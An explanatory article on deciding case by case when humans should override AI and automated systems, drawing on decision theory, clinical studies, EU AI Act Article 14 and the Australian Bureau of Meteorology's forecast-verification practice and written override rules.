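# Deciding case by case when humans should override an AI system

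## What it means to override an AI system case by case

Overriding an AI system means replacing or changing an output it would otherwise have delivered. A radiologist who crosses out a program's diagnosis does this, and so does a weather forecaster who raises the automated temperature by two degrees. Knowing when to override is difficult because a system can make fewer mistakes overall than the people who work with it and still do much worse than they would on some kinds of cases. Leaving every case to such a system wastes what the people know, but having them redo every case makes the results worse overall.

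Researchers were comparing experts with formulas long before modern AI. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' informal judgments with statistical rules. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) recounts his conclusion that the rule would never do worse than the clinician, provided that there were few possible outcomes and both had the same data. Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, start from the same record but ask a question more useful to an organisation that already uses an algorithm. They ask whether human judgment can improve on the best algorithm the organisation can deploy, regardless of which does better on average.

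### Who makes the choice

In the simplest kind of override, a human looks at the system's output, dislikes it and changes it, choosing which cases to override as they come up. In deferral, the system chooses which cases to pass to a human instead of deciding them itself. It uses a deferral policy, a function that assigns each case to the system or to a human, which engineers usually train on data. An intervention rule is a written instruction that says in which kinds of cases a human may or must change the system's output. The people who write the rule choose those kinds in advance, so the person on duty only has to recognise that a case belongs to one of them.

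These arrangements also differ in what the human sees. Under deferral, the final answer comes from one party, and the human may never learn what the machine would have answered. A human who overrides usually has both answers and can settle on something between them, as the forecaster does when moving a temperature halfway. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) distinguishes selecting one party's answer from producing an answer that may differ from both. The arithmetic below assumes selection, which is easier to reason about.

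An intervention rule can sort cases by the system's input or by the type of output required. A hospital using an input rule might have a radiologist read every knee scan from a patient with a metal implant, because metal distorts the image. Under an output rule, the same hospital might accept the program's measurements but have a surgeon make every recommendation to operate, even though both outputs come from the same scan. Staff can follow the output rule without looking at the scan, but the implant rule works only if somebody has recorded the implant.

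### The basic test

Whoever makes the choice, the same comparison tells whether it was a good one. A loss is a number for how bad an answer turns out to be; in the simplest scheme a wrong answer counts 1 and a right one 0. The expected loss is the average over cases of the same type. A human should decide a type of case when

*expected loss of the human's answer + review cost < expected loss of the machine's answer.*

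The review cost is the cost of one human review, measured in the same unit as the errors. Equivalently, the value added by the human, which is the machine's loss minus the human's loss, has to exceed the review cost.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, 900 are type A and 100 are type B. The human is equally good at both types, while the machine is better than the human on type A and far worse on type B.

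| Case type | Cases | Machine's errors | Human's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 45 (5%) | 108 (12%) |
| B | 100 | 35 (35%) | 12 (12%) |
| All | 1,000 | 80 | 120 |

If either the machine or a human must decide every case, the machine is the better choice, with 80 errors to the human's 120. If the machine decides type A and a human decides type B, the total falls to 45 + 12 = 57. The override prevents 23 errors and takes 100 reviews, so it is worthwhile if a review costs less than 0.23 times as much as an error. If an error costs the organisation €200, that limit is €46 per review. Overriding the machine on type A would not be worthwhile even if reviews were free, because human decisions would add 63 errors.

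The total of 57 beats both parties working alone. Researchers call this complementarity, or synergy, and commonly measure it, as here, against whichever party has the lower average loss over all the cases. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) cites a result that complementarity is possible exactly when each party has the advantage on some subset of the cases. The human in the example adds something only because type B exists. If their own error rate on type B were 35%, they would add nothing, and the organisation would still pay for the reviews.

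Suppose that each case has two possible answers and that the human's errors are independent of the machine's. Then in the 100 reviews of type B cases, the human and the machine give the same answer on about 61, so those reviews change nothing. The human corrects a machine error on about 31 and changes a correct answer to a wrong one on about 8, which leaves 23 fewer errors overall. For type A, the same calculation gives about 40 corrections and 103 correct answers changed to wrong ones.

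Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) state this balance as a theorem in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* They assume that the final answer follows both parties whenever they agree, and that the machine is more accurate overall. The combination is then more accurate than either party alone if and only if the human is right more than half the time in cases where the final answer sides with the human against the machine. They call this condition human correction. In the example, it holds for type B, where the human is right in about 80% of disagreements, but not for type A, where the human is right in about 28%.

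Sorting cases by type still leaves avoidable errors. Someone who could always tell which party was right would err only when both were wrong, which is about 10 cases in the thousand if the errors are independent. Finer case types could therefore bring the number of errors down from 57 towards 10. How far it can fall depends on how often the human and the machine err on the same cases. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) shows that when the two parties' errors are negatively correlated, a decision maker who is unsure how good each party's information is can still find strategies that guarantee an improvement. No rule for choosing between the two answers can help when both are wrong.

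Asking the human and the AI how confident they are does not, in general, identify the cases in which the human should override the AI. Peng and colleagues prove that any fixed rule for turning the two stated probabilities into a yes or a no, such as averaging them or following the more confident party, in some situations does worse than the less accurate party, unless the rule in effect always follows the same one. This is true even if both parties are calibrated, meaning that of all the cases to which each gives a 95% chance, 95% turn out as predicted.

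Calibration describes a party's accuracy over all the cases on which it is, say, 95% sure, but a decision to override concerns only the few on which the other party disagrees. Suppose a human is 95% sure of "yes" on 100 cases and is right on 95. The machine answers "no" on six of them. All five of the human's mistakes could be among those six, and then siding with the confident human is wrong five times out of six. The theorem leaves one safe exception, for a party that is completely certain and calibrated. One party can therefore make the decisions while the other steps in only for obvious mistakes. Where nobody can guarantee that the two parties' errors are independent, any more ambitious division of labour requires a record of how both did on the same kinds of case.

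### Why a human can win on a case

One possible reason a machine that is better on average does worse on type B is that it never received a relevant fact. Such cases are usually named after Meehl's example of a broken leg. A formula predicts from a professor's habits that he will very probably go to the cinema tonight, but then someone learns that he has just broken his leg. No sensible person would still rely on the formula, despite its good record on ordinary evenings, because the person and the formula no longer have the same data. Alur and colleagues argue more generally that a more sophisticated algorithm may be no substitute for people who have access to information missing from its training data.

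But broken legs are rare, and people tend to see them too often. Campagner and colleagues interpret their condition of human correction as requiring the human to spot real broken legs more often than they invent exceptions. Such cases are also hard to write rules for, because the next decisive fact may be one that nobody thought to list.

A known defect in the machine is easier to cover with a rule. A program that misreads scans with metal in them will keep doing so, and a rule can specify that condition. Engineers should often repair the program instead, but a repair takes data, computing power and expertise that an organisation may lack, and the system in use has the defect until then. Errors in the data also count as defects of this kind. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), which compares judicial decisions with simple decision rules, gives them as a reason for letting people override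 an algorithm, alongside unusual facts about the individual case.

The human may also be weighing consequences that the machine's objective leaves out. In type A, the machine is wrong on 5% of cases and the human on 12%. Suppose that every machine error is a missed disease, which does ten times the harm of a false alarm, and that every human error is a false alarm. Measured in false alarms, the machine's expected loss per case is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 and the human's is 0.12. A human should then decide type A, even though the machine makes fewer errors, if the loss from a review is less than 0.38 of a false alarm. So the basic test has to use the loss that the organisation and the people affected bear, which may differ from the one that the engineers trained the machine to minimise.

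Some of these consequences are hard to quantify. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* mentions individualized justice, the idea that a decision about a person is more legitimate when a human has considered that person's circumstances. Someone who holds this view may want a human to decide even when the human makes more errors. The basic test can account for this preference only if someone is willing to say how many extra errors a human decision is worth.

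### What happens when people choose for themselves

People who can override an AI system may not do so in the right cases. Campagner and colleagues checked their conditions against data from seven clinical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI system's answer, and then made a final decision. In three of the seven, clinicians using the AI did better than either the clinicians or the AI alone. In a study of knee scans, radiologists kept a correct diagnosis over the AI's wrong one 202 times and a wrong diagnosis over the AI's correct one 238 times. Their final accuracy was 77%, compared with 80% for the AI alone. In a study of colorectal lesions, the corresponding counts were 954 and 251, and final accuracy was 80%, compared with 77% for the clinicians alone and 73% for the AI alone.

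In all four failures, the AI system had performed better than the humans. Campagner and colleagues suggest a "dominance trap", in which a strong system gradually makes people less willing to correct it. Their data also fit a more mundane explanation, which is that a better system leaves people fewer errors to correct and more right answers to reject.

The pattern also holds outside medicine. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination beat the better party by 0.46 standard deviations when that was the human, but fell short by 0.54 when it was the AI. One research team used the same set-up for several tasks. On bird images, the AI scored 73%, people 81% and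 the two together 90%. On fake hotel reviews, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored only 55% and the combination 69%, so involving people lowered the AI's score by four points. AI systems have improved enormously since those experiments, so tasks where the AI alone beats people are presumably now the more common kind.

People may be able to learn to do better than that average suggests. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the analysis and found that only 10 had any condition in which participants learned the right answer after each case. Without that feedback, it is hard to learn where a machine fails. Results were 0.34 standard deviations better with feedback than without it, but the interval around that figure just includes zero, and no experiment had varied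 the feedback deliberately.

In over 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the work between human and AI beforehand, and their small average gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The poor overall results therefore come mostly from people choosing on their own, case by case, whether to override the AI. These results are weak evidence about rules or trained policies that make that choice for people.

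### What the law requires

European law will soon require many organisations to give people the power to override AI systems. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, including systems used in employment, education and law enforcement. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee such a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation, or decide not to use it at all. They must also be able to understand its capacities and limitations and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

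These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending law published in July 2026 postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include the three above, and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. The technical standards that would specify how to comply are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that one standard, on quality management, is finished and the rest are still in development.

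Article 14 requires that people be able to override a high-risk AI system but, with one exception, does not say when they should. The exception applies to one type of output, the identification of a person by a remote biometric identification system. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law may waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. For every other high-risk system, an organisation could give its staff an override button without telling them when to press it and still provide the ability the article requires.

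Two fields use past results rather than guesswork to decide when a human should override a machine. Machine-learning researchers train deferral policies on records of how both the human and the machine did on past cases. Weather forecasters, notably in Australia, have compared their past edits with the weather that followed and used the results to write rules for when to intervene.

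## Measuring where human changes improve the result

The basic test compares two expected losses for each type of case, and an organisation can estimate both from its own past cases if it keeps the right record. If staff edit the machine's answer in place, the original disappears and nobody can work out afterwards whether the edit helped. The procedure, in order, is:

1. Save the machine's output before anyone touches it.
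2. Save the human's version, including on cases where the human changed nothing.
3. Save the outcome, from a source that neither party controls.
4. Sort the cases into types that somebody wrote down before seeing any results.
5. For each type, compute the value added on cases that both parties answered, with an interval around it to show how far chance could have moved it.

Australia's Bureau of Meteorology does this with Jive, a system it began building in 2015. Its forecasters start from the automated forecast, called guidance, and can edit it before the Bureau issues the official one. Loveday, Griffiths and colleagues (2024), in *The Jive Verification System and its Transformative Impact on Weather Forecasting Operations*, explain that Jive stores both versions alongside weather station readings. Staff can then compare the forecasts with what happened, which forecasters call verification.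 If one version is missing for a place and hour, they leave out the other too, because otherwise one version might be judged on easier cases. Their confidence intervals also allow for neighbouring stations sharing the same weather, since a hundred stations under one cold front provide far fewer than a hundred independent cases.

Forecasters' edits improved some forecasts and worsened others. In the Northern Territory's dry season of 2016, forecasters edited the automated temperatures and made them worse without knowing it, because they had no verification results. Once they saw the figures, they mostly left the automated guidance alone, and in later seasons the short-range forecasts gained more than a day of skill. A gain of one day means that a forecast for two days ahead is as good as the old one for tomorrow. In the south-west of Western Australia, the guidance predicted winds that were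 too light, because some of the data used to calibrate it came from instruments at non-standard heights. Forecasters who corrected for this in the winter of 2023 gained one to two days of skill at short range, where weather models have historically gained about one day per decade.

Forecasters also beat the guidance on wind speeds at high mountain peaks. The Bureau interviewed them about their technique and built it into the automated system. In a trial on past weather, the automated version had smaller errors than the forecasters at five to seven days ahead. So when human changes improve the result, that is sometimes a reason to improve the system so that the override is no longer needed.

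### Choosing the score

Human and automated forecasts can be scored against each other only if they predict the same thing. For years the Bureau's automated wind forecast gave a middle estimate of the wind on the hour, while its forecasters aimed closer to the peak within the hour, which was more useful for warnings. Each therefore looked wrong by the other's standard. The Bureau eventually defined two separate wind forecasts. In *Grid-Based Forecasting and the Role of the Weather Forecaster*, Foley, Griffiths and colleagues (2015) had already listed agreement on how to measure a forecast's value as an important step in finding out where forecasters add the most.

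An average can also hide the cases that matter most. By 2019, Australian forecasters left most temperature forecasts to the automated guidance but still adjusted them in extreme heat, believing that they improved on it. The ordinary mean squared error for the "Black Summer" of 2019–20 showed no improvement. But on a score that emphasised temperatures in the top 3% for each station, the forecasters were about a day of skill ahead of the guidance at short range.

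A more obvious way to check their belief would have been to score only the days that turned out extremely hot. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) analyses the problem with this, which is that a forecaster who predicts extreme heat every day does very well on the hot days, while the false alarms fall on days that nobody scores. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, works through the incentives for two rainfall systems. System A is automated, and system B receives A's forecast before issuing its own, as a human editor does. If the agency scores only hours with at least 20 mm of rain, B's best strategy is to always forecast as though heavy rain were certain. B can also manipulate the selection if the agency scores the hours when either system forecast at least 20 mm. Selecting hours by A's forecast alone prevents this, although A's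 developers could then avoid the comparison by never forecasting more than 19.9 mm. These problems matter even if nobody is cheating, because forecasters who habitually exaggerate would still look skilled.

Taggart's solution, which the Bureau used for the Black Summer, keeps every case and splits the squared error into a part for values below a threshold and a part for values above it. With a threshold of 40°C, the upper part is zero on a day when both forecast and outcome stay below 40. It is 4 when the forecast is 38 and the day reaches 42, and 12 when the forecast is 42 and the day reaches 38. Forecasters could not have achieved their gain simply by raising every temperature, because false alarms also count as errors, and in this example the false alarm counts three times as much as the equally large miss.

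The choice between such scores can reverse a ranking. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared three AI weather models with a physics-based one on record-breaking heat, cold and wind in 2022. The physics-based model tended to do better when they scored only the records that occurred, and the AI models generally did better under weighted scores. The AI models forecast too few extremes and mostly lost points through misses, while the physics-based model forecast more of them and lost points through false alarms. No human edited these forecasts, but the choice of score will also affect whether an override that reduces misses but adds false alarms looks good or bad. The organisation has to decide how bad misses and false alarms are before it looks at the results.

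Relative economic value makes that decision explicit by converting forecasts into the expenses of someone who acts on them:

*REV = (expense without a forecast − expense with the forecast) / (expense without a forecast − expense with a perfect forecast).*

Without a forecast, the user either always takes precautions or never does, whichever is cheaper. A relative economic value (REV) of 1 means that the forecast is as useful as perfect foresight, and a value below 0 means that the user would do better to ignore it. *Relative Economic Value (REV)*, a guide in scores, the open-source library to which the Bureau is moving Jive's measures, gives an example from a British motorway. Gritting the road cost £20,000 a night, and a frost on an ungritted road cost £160,000. Over 77 nights the forecasts caught 29 frosts, missed 4 and gave 6 false alarms. Gritting every night would have cost £1.54 million,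 following the forecasts £1.34 million and perfect foresight £0.66 million. The forecasts would therefore have saved £0.20 million of the £0.88 million that perfect foresight would have saved, an REV of 23%.

Suppose that a human editor had caught two of the four missed frosts and raised five more false alarms. The number of wrong forecasts would have risen from 10 to 13, but the expense would have fallen to £1.16 million and the REV would have risen to 43%. The people running the motorway would want to keep the editor despite the extra errors.

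Real figures for costs and losses are very scarce, according to the same guide, so analysts usually plot REV for a range of users. Loveday, Griffiths and colleagues (2019) did this for bushfire danger in *Using verification to inform the automation of fire danger forecasts*. In their early results, the official forecasts were better at predicting whether a day would cross a warning threshold, while the automated ones gave good value on days well below it. Mismatched definitions may again explain part of that difference, because the forecasters were predicting the day's maximum danger and the automated system was predicting the danger on the hour.

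Users may also care how often a forecast changes direction. Australian forecasters said that they avoided changing a forecast if they might have to change it back, and that they distrusted guidance they thought unstable. Van Belle, Wen and colleagues (2026) say that revisions can force costly changes of plan and erode trust. The flip-flop index measures this instability in successive forecasts for the same day. It equals the total size of the changes minus the gap between the highest and lowest forecasts, all divided by two less than the number of forecasts. The example in scores' *Flip-Flop Index* has forecasts of 28, 25, 26, 20, 18, 23 and 21 degrees. The changes add up to 19 and the gap is 10, so the index is 9/5 = 1.8 degrees. A forecast that falls steadily from 28 to 21 scores 0 because it never changes direction.

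In *Flip‐Flop Index*, Griffiths and colleagues (2019) found that the forecasters' suspicion was only partly justified. The forecasters' maximum temperature forecasts were more stable than the automated ones, but the automated chances of rain were often more stable than theirs. The index doesn't compare forecasts with the actual weather, so a forecast that is wrong by the same ten degrees all week gets a perfect score. It can therefore only supplement a measure of error.

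### When an edit adds realism but not accuracy

Australian forecasters routinely edit wind forecasts to better represent two daily effects, the breeze between land and sea and boundary-layer mixing (air near the ground mixing with the air above it). In *Verifying Operational Forecasts of Land–Sea-Breeze and Boundary Layer Mixing Processes*, Short (2020) tested whether the official forecast represented these effects better than unedited guidance did. Short isolated the part of the wind that varies over the day at coastal locations around Australia from June to August 2018, then compared both kinds of forecast with station readings at three spatial scales.

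The edited forecast had a lower mean absolute error than the guidance at the coarsest scale, areas of over 50,000 km², and lower seasonal biases at all three scales. But these gains appeared only at particular times and places, and the edited forecast rarely beat every guidance product at once. According to a plain-language account from CLEX, an Australian research centre for climate extremes, it generally had larger errors than unedited model data at single stations or when averaged over a city-sized area.

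CLEX uses dice to explain how an edit can make a forecast more realistic but less accurate. A red die stands for the weather and a blue die for the forecast. The blue die is a perfectly realistic copy, yet the two numbers differ by 1.94 on average. Replacing the blue die with a ball marked 3.6 reduces the average error to 1.5, even though the ball behaves nothing like a die. (CLEX gives lower figures for both, but the ball still has the smaller error.) Similarly, when a sea breeze arrives an hour later than forecast, the forecast is penalized twice, first for predicting wind too early and again for missing the wind that came later. A smooth forecast with hardly any breeze avoids this double penalty.

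Averaging before scoring reverses the result for the dice, because over many throws the blue die averages 3.5, like the red one, while the ball's forecast is still 3.6. This may be why the edits looked better over large areas. Someone planning for air pollution along a whole coast might prefer the realistic forecast, but someone who needs the wind at one harbour at three o'clock might not. The study could not determine the value of each kind of edit, because forecasters change winds for many reasons and the official forecast contains only their combined changes.

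### How many cases it takes

Suppose the machine answers one group of cases and a human another, and an analyst wants to know whether their error rates, *p₁* and *p₂*, really differ. The usual standard is 5% significance and 80% power. This means a 5% risk of announcing a difference that does not exist and an 80% chance of detecting one that does. The number of cases required in each group, or arm, is approximately

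*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².*

For type B's error rates of 35% and 12%, this gives about 50 cases per arm. Distinguishing 12% from 10% takes about 3,800 per arm. The difference is squared in the denominator, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of cases needed. An organisation that sees 100 cases of a type each year would need 38 years per arm to establish a two-point difference, so it should probably use broader case types.

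Scoring the human and the machine on the same cases usually takes far fewer cases than scoring them in separate arms. Cases that both get right or both get wrong drop out of the comparison, which removes most of the variation between easy and hard cases. Suppose both are wrong on 8% of cases, the human alone on 4% and the machine alone on 2%. Their error rates are then 12% and 10%, and detecting the difference takes about 1,200 paired cases, compared with about 7,700 across two separate arms. The size of the saving depends on how often the two fail on the same cases. If their errors are unrelated, pairing only halves the total.

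The value added also has to exceed the cost of review, which is a stricter test than exceeding zero. For the 100 type B cases, the value added is 0.23 errors per case, with a 95% interval from about 0.12 to 0.34. At €200 per error, that interval is €23 to €69 saved per review. If a review costs €40, these cases are enough to show that overriding reduces errors, but not that the savings cover the cost.

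### What biases the record

Collecting more cases does not help if the record lacks outcomes for the cases where humans overrode the system. A judge who detains a defendant before trial never learns whether that person would have come back to court. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail to explain this problem, known as selective labels, in which past decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees. The problem is especially serious for measuring overrides. If a program would release 100 defendants and the judge detains 20 of them, outcomes exist for the 80 on whom judge and program agreed, but for none of the 20 overrides. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists the same problem in medical testing, child welfare, hiring and credit, among other fields. Weather forecasting avoids it because stations record the temperature whatever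 anyone predicted.

An analyst might use the outcomes of released defendants to estimate what similar detained defendants would have done. This works only if judges released some defendants of every kind and the file contains all the reasons for detaining the others. A judge who overrides the system because of something said in court violates the second condition. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when the file is complete. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains a single answer only under conditions like these; otherwise, it obtains a range of possible answers for certain loss functions. When the stakes permit, the surest remedy is to let the machine's decision stand in a random sample of the cases that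 a human would have overridden.

People also tend to edit the hard cases, so comparing edited cases with unedited ones can make helpful edits look harmful. Suppose forecasters edit the guidance on 50 stormy days and their average error is 3 degrees, against 1.5 degrees on 200 calm days that they left alone. If the saved guidance was off by an average of 4 degrees on the stormy days, the edits reduced the error by a quarter, even though it was still twice the error on calm days. Step 1 of the procedure avoids this mistake, but the organisation still can't tell from the record what the forecasters would have done on the calm days. To find out, it needs shadow output, which is the answer of the party that did not decide the case, recorded for later scoring. It can get this by asking people to answer a random sample of machine-decided cases, preferably before they see the machine's answer.

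The remaining bias comes from how the analyst chooses case types. With 20 types and no real difference in any of them, the chance that at least one appears significant at the 5% level is 64% if the tests are independent. An analyst who searches for the types on which humans did best will find some, and will overestimate the benefit even where it is real. Fixing the types in advance prevents this, as does searching one year's cases and testing on the next year's. The types must also be recognisable before the outcome is known, for the same reason that the scoring of hot days failed. A forecaster who has to decide today can use "days with guidance of 38°C or more" as a case type, but not "days that reached 40°C".

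### Testing whether people know something the machine cannot learn

Value added measures the net effect of human changes, so it can be negative even when people have useful knowledge, if they combine it with poor judgment. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for the knowledge alone. It starts with two patients whose recorded data are identical, so any algorithm using those data must treat them alike. A doctor admits one and sends the other home. If the admitted patient was the one who needed a bed, the doctor either knew something that wasn't in the data or got lucky.

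The test checks whether doctors use information beyond the recorded data. It pairs patients who are as similar as possible on that data, swaps the doctor's two decisions in each pair with probability one half, and counts the errors in the shuffled data. If doctors used only the recorded data, their real decisions should look like any other shuffle. The test repeats the shuffle 1,000 times, and the share of shuffles with as few errors as the real data is roughly the probability that doctors would do this well by luck alone.

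The team applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding at three American hospitals. Guidelines recommend assessing such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which uses nine inputs such as pulse and blood pressure. The doctors admitted 86% of the patients and made the right decision for 55%. Admitting only patients who scored above 1 would have been right for 60%. It would also have caught 98% of the patients who needed admission, while the doctors caught 99%. Based on these figures, a hospital might want to automate the decision.

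In 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs to the score, swapping the doctors' decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in only 2. Chance alone would produce a split this lopsided less than one time in 1,000. The result holds however one weighs misses against false alarms, because each of the 42 swaps would turn a correct admission and a correct discharge into a miss and a false alarm. The doctors may have known something the score omits, such as which patients were taking blood thinners. No algorithm restricted to the score's nine inputs could match that knowledge, although one with a tenth input might. The test does not show that doctors should overrule the score in general, and swapping changed the number of errors in only 44 of the 1,000 pairs, which suggests that the doctors' extra knowledge matters for a small share of patients.

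Identical inputs are easy to find with nine numbers and practically impossible with X-rays. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore look for groups of inputs that "look the same" to a whole class of algorithms. A group *S* qualifies if, for every algorithm *f* in the class,

*|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α,*

where *X* is the input, *Y* the outcome and *α* a small number. In words, inside the group no algorithm's prediction has more than a trace of a linear relationship with the outcome. If a human's prediction still does, the human is adding something. The authors prove that a simple regression on the human's answer within each group then has a lower squared error than any algorithm in the class, by at least four times the squared covariance between human answer and outcome, give or take 2*α*.

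The study tested this on 500 chest X-rays, comparing eight leading algorithms with three radiologists at detecting atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung. Overall, neither the radiologists nor the algorithms were clearly better. But all eight algorithms answered "yes" for a group of 148 patients (29.6%), and the radiologists could identify some of the patients in that group who did not have it. Within this group, each radiologist scored higher than every algorithm on the study's correlation measure.

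It is less clear whether a hospital should let radiologists override the algorithms for these patients. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 had the condition and 42 did not, so the algorithms made 42 errors, all false alarms. The radiologists made 41, 51 and 41 errors, and theirs included missed cases. Under the basic test, replacing the algorithms' answer with a radiologist's gains almost nothing, and it makes the result worse if misses are worse than false alarms. The radiologists' knowledge is better used to adjust a probability. In this group, a "no" from the first radiologist lowers the chance of atelectasis from 72% to 49%, and a "yes" raises it to 79%. This helps if a decision, such as whether to order another scan, depends on where in that range the patient falls. The researchers also warn that they chose the group by looking at the algorithms' predictions, so their confidence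 intervals for the algorithms are not strictly valid.

Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, applied the swap test at Georgia State University, where advisers used an algorithm that flagged students at risk. They examined 20 kinds of advice across 3,507 meetings with 424 students. Because they ran 40 tests for each outcome and time span, they used a stricter threshold for significance. Five kinds of advice passed the test, and these made up two thirds of all advice. Three of the five were associated with worse results, such as lower grades. That could mean that the advice did harm, or that advisers had spotted students in trouble whom the administrative data did not reveal. The study proves that such data alone cannot settle which explanation is right, because advice, unlike a weather forecast, may change the outcome. The researchers also examined the advisers'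 notes, which mentioned money problems and personal circumstances that no algorithm had access to.

Other recent work measures how much relevant information humans and AI each have. In one experiment in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), AI predictions contained about 65% of the information available for the decision, and unaided human decisions contained about 15%. Decisions by people who had seen the AI's predictions contained only about 30%, so they did not use much of the information in those predictions. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the marginal value of an AI as the improvement it offers someone who already has the human's information. A new model can score much higher by itself and still have almost no marginal value for an expert, if it has learned only what the expert already knew.

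## Written override rules in forecasting offices

An office that knows where its forecasters improve on the guidance can write a rule that limits their changes to those cases. Australia's Bureau of Meteorology did this in 2019, after a decade in which forecasters could edit almost everything they issued. Under the older method, described in *The changing role of operational meteorologists* (Sturrock and Griffiths, 2020), each of seven regional teams chose a weather model or a blend of models as its starting point, then edited maps of elements such as temperature, wind and rain for the next seven days. Software turned the finished maps into text forecasts.

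Letting forecasters edit freely had side effects. In extreme cases, forecast rain or fog ended abruptly at a state border, where one team's area met another's. Some forecasters changed a map only to make the software produce the wording they wanted, which could make the map worse. Each edit also led to others, since a forecast dew point cannot be higher than the temperature and the waves have to be consistent with the wind. People at the Bureau began to ask whether the gain in accuracy justified the hours spent editing.

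### An automated first forecast

The alternative came from the New South Wales office. *Streamlining the graphical forecast process* (Just and Foley, 2020) reports that managers there worried about how much work it took to draw seven days of maps, and wanted forecasters to concentrate on dangerous weather and the next few days. Staff compared the forecasters' maps for days 5 to 7 with those a standard process would have produced and found no obvious loss of quality. In 2012 local meteorologists turned that process into an application called FirstCutForecast, which fills in the maps largely from a blend of weather models after correcting each model's known biases. From then on, forecasters changed days 5 to 7 only if they could give a strong reason based on the effect on the community.

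Other offices hardly used the application for years. Early versions could not forecast thunderstorms, drizzle, fog or frost, and labelled all precipitation as either showers or snow showers. Many forecasters thought the blended guidance was poor, or feared it would change direction with every update. Their managers did not push them to use the application.

Verification helped to change this. From 2015, Bureau researchers compared the issued forecasts with what FirstCutForecast would have produced and found them mostly similar in quality. Under the basic test, that is enough to justify automation, because editing takes time without improving the forecast. Foley, Griffiths and colleagues (2019) report in *Using Evidence to Streamline Forecast Production* that the case for relying on automated output was particularly strong for the later days of the forecast.

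New national procedures, introduced in stages in mid-2018 and mid-2019, made FirstCutForecast the standard starting point for days 3 to 7. Forecasters kept full control of the forecasts for today, tomorrow and the day after. By the end of 2019, the seven offices were on average running the application about as often as New South Wales, although that count does not measure how much they edited its output afterwards. The Bureau named the whole procedure the Optimised Forecast Process.

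Lead time is a convenient way to sort cases in a written rule, because everyone on duty knows how many days ahead a forecast is. The verification gave the Bureau a reason to set a cutoff, but the choice of day looks more like a management decision. New South Wales had set the cutoff at day 5, and the national procedures moved it to day 3 after the guidance and the application improved.

### The assessment matrix

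For days 3 to 7, a forecaster loads the automated forecast, compares it with the weather they expect, and uses a matrix to decide whether to change it. One side of the matrix is the probability of the expected weather, which stands for confidence in the forecast. The other is the value of intervening, meaning how much a change would matter to the people who use the forecast. The matrix gives one of three results:

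- **No intervention**: a change would have no effect on what the forecast or warning service achieves.
- **Intervention recommended**: a change would have a demonstrable effect.
- **Intervention required**: a change would have a critical effect.

Sturrock and Griffiths work through several situations, including these three.

| Situation | Probability | Value of intervening | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
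| Possible tropical cyclone, six days ahead | Unlikely | Extremely High | Recommended |
| Thunderstorms over burning country, three to four days ahead | Likely | High to Very High | Recommended or required |
| The same thunderstorms over land without fires or drought | Likely | Low to Moderate | No intervention |

Six days ahead, the models may show several possible tracks for a cyclone, each of them unlikely. The matrix then recommends a change only if the value of making it is Extremely High. A developing or possible cyclone meets that standard because the maps and text need to agree with what the Bureau is telling the public about it.

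A simple calculation shows why low confidence should raise the bar so far. Suppose an edit does good worth *b* if the expected weather arrives and harm worth *h* if it does not. If the probability is *p* and the forecaster's time is free, editing is worthwhile when

*p × b > (1 − p) × h.*

At a probability of 80%, the benefit has to be more than a quarter of the possible harm. At 20%, it has to be more than four times the harm, so the required benefit is sixteen times as large. (The Bureau's matrix uses words, and these percentages are only for illustration.)

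The thunderstorm case comes from October 2019, when bushfires flared up in north-east New South Wales and south-east Queensland. On 8 October the models predicted 10 to 20 mm of rain over the fires for the 11th and 12th. That much rain would have helped put the fires out if it was widespread. But the forecasters concluded that it would come from thunderstorms, which might leave less than 1 mm in one place and well over 20 mm in another. The storms could also bring lightning that started new fires and gusts that drove existing ones in unpredictable directions.

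The forecasters were largely satisfied with the automated chance of rain, although those in Queensland adjusted it in places. They mainly changed the thunderstorm forecast. The Queensland team redrew the areas where storms were likely, and the New South Wales team changed the wording about them. A fire agency reading the result would learn that rain was likely but that the agency should not count on it.

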